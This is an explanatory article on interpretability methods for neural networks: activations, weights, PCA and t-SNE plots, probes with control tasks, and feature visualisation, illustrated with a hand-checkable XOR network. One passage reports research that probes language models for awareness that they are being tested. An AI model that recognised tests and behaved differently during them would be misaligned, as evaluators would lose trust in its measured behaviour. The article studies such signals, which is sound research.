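# Interpreting neural networks from their activations, their weights and linear approximations

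## What can be observed in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations. It learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks label photographs, translate text and run chatbots. Interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned and why it produces its outputs. This is needed because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). What a network learns is stored as a long list of numbers. A researcher can observe the further numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, examine the learned numbers themselves, or fit a simpler formula to the network's behaviour.

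### Units, weights and layers

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line (the non-linearity). The result is the unit's activation. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The non-linearity in this example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, and it turns 0.87 into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

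A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps so that the outputs fit the examples better. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs. Their activations form a vector h, an ordered list of numbers, and their weights form a matrix W with one row per unit. The layer computes h = g(Wx + b), where x is the vector of inputs, b is the vector of biases and g is the non-linearity. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In networks that process images, "unit" can also mean a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image.

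Without the non-linearity, a network with many layers could compute no more than a single layer can. A linear function here is one that multiplies each input by a constant, sums the results and may add another constant. Feeding one linear layer into another gives U(Wx + b) + c = (UW)x + (Ub + c), which is also a linear function of x, and adding more linear layers doesn't change this.

### The example network

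The network that serves as the example from here on is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

Nine numbers define the network. The four weights into the hidden layer all equal 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Jurafsky and Martin use the same network, apart from a final ReLU that doesn't change the table below, and credit it to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The weights were chosen by hand, whereas a real network would have to learn them.

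| x1 | x2 | total into h1 | total into h2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear function a·x1 + b·x2 + c can compute it. The linear function's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the XOR values add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Applying a threshold t to the linear function does not help. If the output were 1 exactly when the function exceeds t, its values at the unequal inputs would add up to more than 2t and those at the equal inputs to at most 2t, but the two sums are equal. A linear function fitted to the four cases by least squares gives both inputs a weight of zero and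 outputs ½ for every input, as the chapter *deep feedforward networks* in the Goodfellow textbook notes.

The hidden layer gets around the obstacle by mapping (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The linear function h1 − 2·h2 then gives the right answer for every input. Only one of the eight totals in the table is negative, the −1 that h2 clips to 0 when both inputs are 0. Without the clipping, the network would compute 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 for that input instead of 0.

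### Why the program does not reveal what the network has learned

A program that runs the example network needs only a few lines: multiply, add, clip, multiply, add. If any of the nine numbers changes, the same lines run a different network. With an output weight of −1 in place of −2, the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 1, and the program computes ordinary "or". With output weights of 0 and 1, it computes "and". Someone who had the program without the numbers could not tell which of these functions it would compute.

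The same holds for language models, which generate text by predicting one piece after another. In *microgpt* (2026), Karpathy wrote a complete language model in 200 lines of Python and trained it on about 32,000 first names. It has 4,192 weights, which start as small random numbers. Over 1,000 training steps, its loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the correct next character, falls from about 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. The trained model produces plausible invented names such as "karai" and "vialan". Training doesn't change the function that maps letters to predictions, and no line in that function specifies which letters tend to follow which. Karpathy writes that "the parameters are the knowledge of the model", where "parameters" is the general word for weights and biases. In the comments on his code, one reader describes using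 the same architecture to generate stories in emoji, and another presents a version that generates melodies.

A neural network's source code shows details such as how many layers it has, how they connect and which procedure trained them, but it doesn't show what the training put into the weights. A model with 4,192 weights is small enough to print in full. According to Karpathy, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.6 billion, and modern language models have hundreds of billions.

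### Query access and weight access

How much of this a researcher can measure depends on what the network's owner allows. With query access, or black-box access, a researcher can send inputs and see the outputs. With weight access, or white-box access, the researcher also has the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of grey-box access between these two, in which an outsider sees some internal quantities, such as a few activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. It classes access to source code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access.

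Someone who can only query a network can still measure how often it errs on a set of test cases and how its output changes when part of an input changes. They can also collect enough input-output pairs to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the network's predictions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that such measurements capture how the system actually behaves and are easy to repeat. By contrast, an auditor testing a company's human recruiters for discrimination in the same way would have to gather them all and have them judge many applications.

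Querying a model does not establish how it works inside. Mueller's 2026 lecture slides, *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, present a classifier that correctly labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. The classifier only checks for six listed words and answers "positive" when it finds none of them. It therefore labels "It was dreadful" as positive, but a tester would have to think of trying such a sentence to find the error.

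Even a complete set of test cases may not show how a network computes its outputs. Suppose a second network has hidden units max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1) and outputs their sum, which is the distance between the two inputs. On the four binary inputs it gives 0, 1, 1, 0, just as the example network does, but it uses the difference between the inputs where the example network uses their sum. The outputs differ only on inputs outside the table, such as x1 = x2 = 0.5, where the example network gives 1 and the second gives 0. Barez and colleagues describe the same situation in large models, where two networks with identical input–output behaviour may run very different computations, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts.

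Anyone who has a network's weights can observe more than its outputs. They can run the network on any input and record every activation in every layer. They can also read the weight matrices directly, overwrite an activation and see how the output changes, or continue the training. They can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as any one number inside the network changes. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement that doesn't require a copy of the weights, in which outsiders can run any procedures they like on a system but cannot take its parameters away. Many commercial deployments don't offer this access, and Barez and colleagues note that activations are often unavailable there.

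### Three kinds of evidence

Activations show what a part of the network responds to. In the example, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 over the four input pairs, so on these pairs it counts the ones. h2 takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, so it is active only when both inputs are 1. Recording activations requires access to the weights or grey-box access that includes activations. The researcher must also run the network on inputs, so the findings always depend on which inputs were tried.

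The weights show how training has structured the network, and they can be read without running it. In the example, both rows of the hidden weight matrix are (1, 1), so the hidden layer receives only the sum x1 + x2. Later parts of the network therefore receive the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), and for (0.3, 0.4) as for (0.7, 0). This holds for every possible input, including untested ones. In large matrices, such patterns are not visible at a glance, so researchers use statistics of the whole matrix.

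Researchers use a fitted approximation to answer a third question: which inputs change a prediction, and in which direction. They vary the inputs, record the outputs and fit a simple formula, usually a linear one, then read the answer from its coefficients. This requires only the ability to query the network. Teaching material often introduces methods through the questions they help answer. For instance, the course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) pair "How did the model make that prediction?" with methods that highlight the important words of an input, and the question of what a model encodes about its user with methods that read its internal activations.

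This kind of work is much older than current models. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a single unit cannot compute XOR, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed how hidden units overcome this limit by forming an internal representation of the input. For XOR, adding a feature that detects when both inputs are on is enough, and h2 is that feature in the example. Barez and colleagues trace the later steps. In 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to the activations of a small network as it read sentences word by word. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image network and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Between 2016 and 2019 many groups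 trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word, from a layer's activations. This work produced a long list of information that networks contain and a dispute over what one may conclude from it.

### Presence, use and prediction

Much of that dispute comes from confusing three claims: that the network contains a piece of information, that the network uses it, and that some description predicts what the network will do.

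Information is present in a layer if some procedure can read it off the activations. In a network without randomness, the input determines every activation, so a hidden layer cannot hold information that the input lacked. *Before the Choice* (2026) observes that the way the network represents and organises the information changes from layer to layer. Whether information counts as present therefore depends on the procedure used to read it. A linear probe can read the answer to XOR from h1 and h2 but not from x1 and x2, even though x1 and x2 fully determine it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes more generally that a restricted probe may miss information that is there but hard to extract.

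A probe can recover information that the network does not use. If we add a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1), to the example network and give it an output weight of 0, a probe on the hidden layer can recover x1 perfectly. This was impossible before because (0, 1) and (1, 0) fell on the same point. The output does not depend on h3, so the network does not use what the probe has found. According to *Before the Choice*, Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes on real networks can also reach high accuracy on properties that a model does not need for its task. Language models hold much information beyond their next prediction, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists the grammatical structure of sentences and the truth of statements among the things that probes have recovered. It adds that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it has any effect.

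To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information about a property from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. In the example, holding h2 at 0 for every input gives the outputs 0, 1, 1, 2. The intervention changes the output only when both inputs are 1, so the network relies on h2 in that case.

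A description can predict a network's behaviour without matching what the network computes. "The output is the distance between x1 and x2" is right for all four binary inputs, although the example network never computes a difference. The same description fails at x1 = x2 = 0.5, so its success also depends on the range of inputs it is meant to cover. Knowing that the network uses h2 is not enough to predict the output either, because a prediction also requires knowing whether h2 raises or lowers the output, and by how much. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues regard showing that an intervention changes a behaviour as a much weaker claim than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. Each of the three claims needs its own test, and often also a null comparison, in which the researcher repeats the analysis on a network that cannot contain what they are looking for, such as one with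 random weights.

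## Recording activations and plotting them

Recording the hidden layer of the example network gives two numbers per input, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. A layer of a large language model gives thousands, so the researcher has to select, average and compress them before plotting them, and each of these steps affects the plot.

### From inputs to stored vectors

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, applied the whole procedure to two language models, GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B. They used passages from books written before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 for LLaMa. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model computes a separate activation vector for each one. Their software can also feed in single tokens from the model's vocabulary, which removes the influence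 of context. Modern texts or computer code might give different plots from these old books.

The next choice is which layers to record. Both models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network called the MLP. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Ning and colleagues recorded six vectors per block, including the separate outputs of the attention component and the MLP, and the residual stream after each addition. It is easy to record the wrong vector. Jiang (2026) notes in *Refit the Probe* that, for one common family of models, the last vector in the software's list of hidden states has already passed through a final normalisation, so it is not the output of the last block.

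Storage also limits how many activations can be recorded. LLaMa-7B has 32 blocks, so recording six vectors per block for each of 131,072 tokens produces about 25 million vectors. Each has 4,096 numbers, so together they take up roughly 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Ning and colleagues compressed each vector to 512 numbers before plotting, but used the full vectors to measure lengths.

Plotting every vector gives an unreadable cloud, so researchers often average the vectors first. Averaging over texts leaves the differences between positions. In GPT-2, these averages form a helix, which comes from the vectors that the model adds to mark each token's position. Averaging over positions removes the helix and leaves the differences between texts. Researchers who need one vector per text can average the vectors of its tokens or use the last token's vector, which in models like GPT-2 is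 the only token vector that can depend on the whole text.

Researchers have to deal with a few very long vectors before plotting activations. In the middle layers of both models, the first token of a text has a far longer vector than the rest, and in LLaMa this happens with almost any token in first place. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the effect in ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance (the total squared spread of the activations) in the middle layers lay along a single direction. Leaving out the first token cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so researchers need to check whether this works for each model. Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before further analysis, while Ning and colleagues scale every vector to length 1. Scaling discards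 any information in the length, and it fails for the example network's vector (0, 0), which has no direction.

Small choices of this kind can matter more than the effect under study. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran 12 versions of a published type of analysis. All of them fitted the published description, but they differed in details such as which layers to count, whether to drop blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the final score, more than any other single factor.

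### Heat maps

The simplest plot of a layer's activations is a heat map, a grid with one row per input or token and one column per unit, where the colour of each cell shows the activation. For the example network, the heat map has four rows and two columns, and the rows for (0, 1) and (1, 0) have identical colours.

Only the colours carry meaning, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Neighbouring columns may have nothing in common, and if someone sorts the columns by similarity, the size and shape of the resulting blocks depend on the sorting method. The colours also depend on the scale. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations that reach around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. On a scale that runs up to 8,000, an activation of 30 looks like zero. Giving each column its own scale solves this problem, but then colours can't be compared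 across columns.

The row labels can mislead as well. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) followed token vectors through transformers and found that by the middle layers the vectors had lost much of their resemblance to their starting values, because every layer mixes in information from other positions. A row labeled "dog" therefore describes more than the word "dog". The researchers also made heat maps of attention weights, which set how much each position draws on each other position. The maps still seemed to show linguistic structure after the researchers shuffled the token vectors or added noise.

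### Principal component analysis

A scatter plot shows each input as one dot, which requires reducing the layer to two numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) does so by finding the directions along which the activations vary most. If h̄ is the average of the n recorded vectors hᵢ, their covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The principal components are the vectors v of length 1 that satisfy Cv = λv, in order of decreasing λ. Each λ is the variance along its component, so dividing it by the sum of all the λs gives that component's share of the total variance. The coordinate of input i on component v is v · (hᵢ − h̄), and the usual plot shows each input's first two coordinates.

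The example network has only two hidden units, so we can plot h1 against h2 directly and compare the result with PCA.

| x1, x2 | XOR | h1 | h2 | first component | second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.27 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.24 | −0.17 |

The four inputs give three dots, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), because the two inputs with answer 1 share the middle one. The line h1 − 2·h2 = ½ has the middle dot on one side and the other two on the other, so it separates the answers, which no line could do in the input space. The average vector is (1, 0.25), and C has 0.5 and 0.1875 on its diagonal and 0.25 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0.639 and 0.049, so the first component accounts for 93% of the variance. On that component, the two inputs with answer 1 lie between the two with answer 0,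 so no single threshold separates the answers. The second component, with 7% of the variance, separates them at zero. A researcher who kept only the first component could wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't encode the answer.

A plot of principal components can also hide differences between activations in large models. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examined a language model that had learned two datasets one after the other. The activations for the two datasets overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components, which together accounted for less than 13% of the variance. A linear probe could still separate them using a direction with little variance.

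PCA projects the activation vectors at right angles onto a plane, so two dots are never farther apart in the plot than their vectors are in the layer, provided both axes use the same scale. Vectors whose dots overlap may still be far apart along a component that the plot leaves out. The amount of variance left out differs greatly between datasets. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), the first two components held about 49% of the variance for one set of brain cells but only 6.6% for 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors.

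### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA plotted the Wikipedia paragraphs as a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters that corresponded to topics such as video games and mathematics. Those two methods try to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours rather than preserve variance, as PCA does.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how t-SNE works. For each point i, it turns the distances d to the other points into probabilities:

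p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over all points except i

Close neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get probabilities near zero. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the method chooses each σᵢ to match it. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by n, which gives one value Pᵢⱼ per pair. For the two-dimensional plot, it computes similar values Qᵢⱼ, which are proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). It then moves the dots to minimise Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ), which becomes large when two neighbours end up far apart. The final arrangement can depend on where the dots start. UMAP also begins with nearest neighbours, 15 per point by default, but pulls them together more strongly, so its clusters look tighter.

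Such a plot mainly shows which points are neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the distances between clusters are a poor guide to the distances in the layer, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that the relative sizes of the clusters may not match the original data either. Even the separation between clusters can mislead. Adding the same constant c to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels. If the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20, which are almost equal, but t-SNE produces the same plots. Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data with hardly any clustering.

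They also found that real clusters can disappear from a plot. They drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated, and then added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the t-SNE plot no longer showed two clusters. The PCA plot hardly changed. Adding a single point affected UMAP less, but adding several such points changed its clusters too. t-SNE also can't show an outlier as extremely far from the rest, and often places it inside a cluster.

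The results also vary between runs. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), two UMAP runs with the same default settings produced different plots of one dataset, and only one plot split a class in two. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tested t-SNE and UMAP on data that included biological measurements by adding noise, duplicating outliers and resampling. t-SNE generally preserved neighbours better than UMAP, and its distances changed less between resamplings, but noise and duplicated outliers also visibly altered its plots.

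A pattern deserves more confidence if it appears under more than one method. Ning and colleagues found that the outputs of attention components and MLPs occupy separate regions in the middle blocks of both their models. The separation appeared with PCA, with and without scaling, and in every repeated UMAP run, although in some of the LLaMa runs a few outliers compressed the rest of the points into a small part of the plot. De Bodt and colleagues advise researchers to use two-dimensional plots to form hypotheses, then test them on the original vectors.

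### Probes

A probe is the usual way to test on the full vectors whether a layer separates two kinds of input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label a set of inputs with the property, for instance "past tense" or "present tense".
2. Run the network on them without changing its weights, and record one layer's activations.
3. Set some of the inputs aside for testing.
4. Fit a classifier to the rest. A linear probe computes w · h + b and answers "yes" if the result is positive.
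5. Measure its accuracy on the test inputs, and repeat for the other layers.

In the example network, the weights w = (1, −2) and b = −½ define a line in the plot of h1 against h2 that separates the inputs with XOR answer 1 from those with answer 0. A probe fitted differently can do worse. One popular shortcut sets w to the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Here the averages are (1, 0) for answer 1 and (1, 0.5) for answer 0, so their difference points along h2 alone. Since h2 is 0 for three of the four inputs, a probe along this direction gives those three the same answer and gets at most three of the four inputs right.

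A probe's high accuracy may come from its own learning rather than from the layer. A straight line can split three points into any two groups unless the points all lie on one line. Similarly, a linear probe on 4,096 units can fit almost any labelling of 4,097 inputs, so it needs separate test inputs. Even these are not enough if the same words occur in the training and test sets, since the probe can memorise a label for each word.

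Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5.

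For the example network, the same calculation uses all 16 ways to label its four inputs with 0 or 1. A linear probe on the hidden layer reproduces eight of these labelings perfectly. The other eight give different labels to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which share a hidden vector, so the probe gets three of the four inputs right. Its average accuracy across the 16 labelings is 87.5%, so its perfect score on XOR has a selectivity of only 12.5 percentage points.

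Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to limit a probe's capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Penalising large weights also helped, as did using fewer training examples for the part-of-speech task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular method, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read.

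*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are unnatural and reward pure memorising, because they give a word like "love" one fixed label even though it can be a noun or a verb in English. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which also reflects how hard the property is to extract. Researchers also commonly compare a probe with one trained on a network with random weights.

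Control tasks remain in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains linear probes on two open language models and reports selectivity averaged over several runs. In its tests on word sequences, no sequence appears in both the training and test data, so memorising sequences doesn't help. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for a signal that a model is processing a test rather than a real request. It fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and compared the best ones with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

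Controls that use random labels or random directions can miss a probe's dependence on the wording of its inputs. Noël built probes for the same signal from 36 pairs of wordings. In each pair, one wording presented a task as a test and the other presented the same task as ordinary use. Two probes built from the same wordings but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical). Between probes built from different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four models of increasing size, the correlation between size and probe score was −0.82 with one pair of wordings and +0.94 with another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding more wordings improved the comparison between models, but adding more test items barely helped. A probe result from only one pair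 of wordings is therefore weak evidence about the model.

Failure is weak evidence too, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, because a linear probe can miss information that is present in the layer.

### Readable information that the network may not use

Even with good controls, a probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for networks trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When networks trained on mixed tenses started with random vectors instead,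 accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

A common intervention is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the network performs worse. In the example network, deleting the direction (1, −2) moves the vector (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4) and leaves (0, 0) and (2, 1) in place. The network then outputs 0 for every input. Because the three points lie on one line, with the point whose correct answer is 1 between the other two, even a newly trained linear probe cannot recover the answer.

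Larger layers often hold the same information in several directions. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, deleted the direction a probe had found, and then fitted a new probe. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In one transformer, the deletion reduced the network's accuracy at the task by almost a third, although a probe could still read the nesting depth as well as before. In other networks the deletion didn't reduce task accuracy, but that didn't show the information was irrelevant, since it was still in the activations.

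Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than guessing, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two larger, pretrained models, the full deletion removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%. In all the pretrained models, probes detected the information best several blocks after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where a network relies on the information. Even the full deletion removes only what a linear probe can detect. In the example network, a probe with a hidden layer could still identify the middle point after the deletion.

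## Finding out what a single unit responds to

Probing starts from a property the researcher has chosen, such as tense. Researchers can also start from a single unit and look for the inputs that activate it most, hoping that these inputs have something recognisable in common. They either search a dataset for such inputs or construct one by optimisation.

### Searching a dataset

A unit's top-activating examples are the inputs in a dataset for which its activation is highest. To find them, a researcher runs the network on the whole dataset, records the unit's activation for each input, sorts the inputs by activation and looks at the first nine or ten. A channel in an image network has a separate activation at every position, so researchers often average its activations over each image before sorting.

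In the example network, we can treat the output as the unit. Of the four binary inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the highest output, 1. A researcher would conclude that the unit is active when exactly one input is on, which is correct for this dataset.

Top-activating examples are real inputs, so they are easy to recognise, and the researcher can also look at inputs with moderate activations. However, when two things usually occur together, top-activating examples may not show which one the unit responds to. If the footballs in a dataset nearly always lie on grass, a unit that responds to footballs and one that responds to grass can have the same top-activating examples. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) therefore argues for constructing inputs by optimisation, which can separate what activates a unit from what only occurs alongside it.

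### Constructing an input by gradient ascent

Feature visualisation goes back to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out its basic form. Let a(x) be the unit's activation for the input x. The researcher begins with some input, usually random noise, and repeats the update

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives the activation's rate of change with respect to each number in the input, which for an image means each colour value of each pixel. The constant η sets the size of the step. Unlike training, this procedure changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. It finds only a local maximum, an input for which no small change raises the activation.

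In the example network, suppose the ascent starts from (0.25, 0.25), where the output is 0.5. While x1 + x2 is below 1, h2 stays at 0 and the output equals x1 + x2, so the gradient is (1, 1). With η = 0.05, each step adds 0.05 to both inputs and raises the output by 0.1. After five steps, the output reaches 1 at (0.5, 0.5). This is the network's highest possible output, because the output is 2 − (x1 + x2) once x1 + x2 exceeds 1. A sixth step of the same size would overshoot to (0.55, 0.55) and lower the output to 0.9, so the researcher also has to decide when to stop.

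The ascent has found an input that is not in the dataset. It is one of many maxima, because every input with x1 + x2 = 1 gives an output of 1. Each step changes both inputs equally, so the difference between them stays the same, and an ascent from (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8). A researcher who saw only (0.5, 0.5) might think that the unit responds to equal inputs, but the equality comes from the starting point. The ascent can also fail to start, as it does for h2 from (0.25, 0.25). The total into h2 there is −0.5, which the ReLU clips to 0, and small changes to the inputs leave it clipped, so the gradient is zero.

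Large models also give different results from run to run. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model of the brain's responses and repeated the ascent several times for a brain region known to respond to faces. Every run produced a picture that looked like faces, but the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Even runs with identical random seeds diverged because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The paper recommends generating several pictures and choosing a representative one by eye, although this favours the picture that fits the researcher's expectations.

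Several pictures are more useful if they are made to differ. *Feature Visualization* does this by optimising a group of images together and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For one unit, a single picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The more varied set included pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The top-activating examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The extra term can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, because they make the pictures differ.

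### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

In an image network, the plain update rule produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activates the unit strongly. One reason is the number of inputs, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a unit gives each input a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the unit's total by about 15, although the change looks like faint static. Photographs hardly ever contain this exact pattern, so training doesn't correct the network's response to it.

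A second cause, according to *Feature Visualization*, is that many image networks shrink the image from layer to layer by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The article relates the resulting images to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes, but says that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

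### Keeping the image natural

The simplest remedies suppress fine detail by blurring the image after each step or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, but they also weaken real edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. This keeps static from building up, because its effect on the unit depends on exact pixel positions. A shape such as an ear keeps its effect when the image moves, so it builds up over many steps.

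The Fourier parameterisation changes the numbers that the ascent adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming broad shapes and high frequencies forming fine detail. The Fourier transform F converts pixels into the coefficients of these waves, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts them back. The researcher applies gradient ascent to coefficients z and computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

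where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and w boosts the low frequencies. The maxima stay where they were, but the steepest route now runs through broad shapes first, so the ascent tends to end at a different maximum.

This, combined with about a dozen kinds of random transformation, worked on the image networks of 2017 but failed on later ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the pictures it produced for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, writes each coefficient as z = r·e^(iφ), where the magnitude r sets the strength of a wave and the phase φ sets its position. It fixes every r at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes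 still allows any recognisable shape. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

More natural pictures activate the unit less. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's cropping, its noise and its mask over unimportant areas, the output units' activation rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs of the class. They also warn that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, a picture that shows this may have to look unnatural too.

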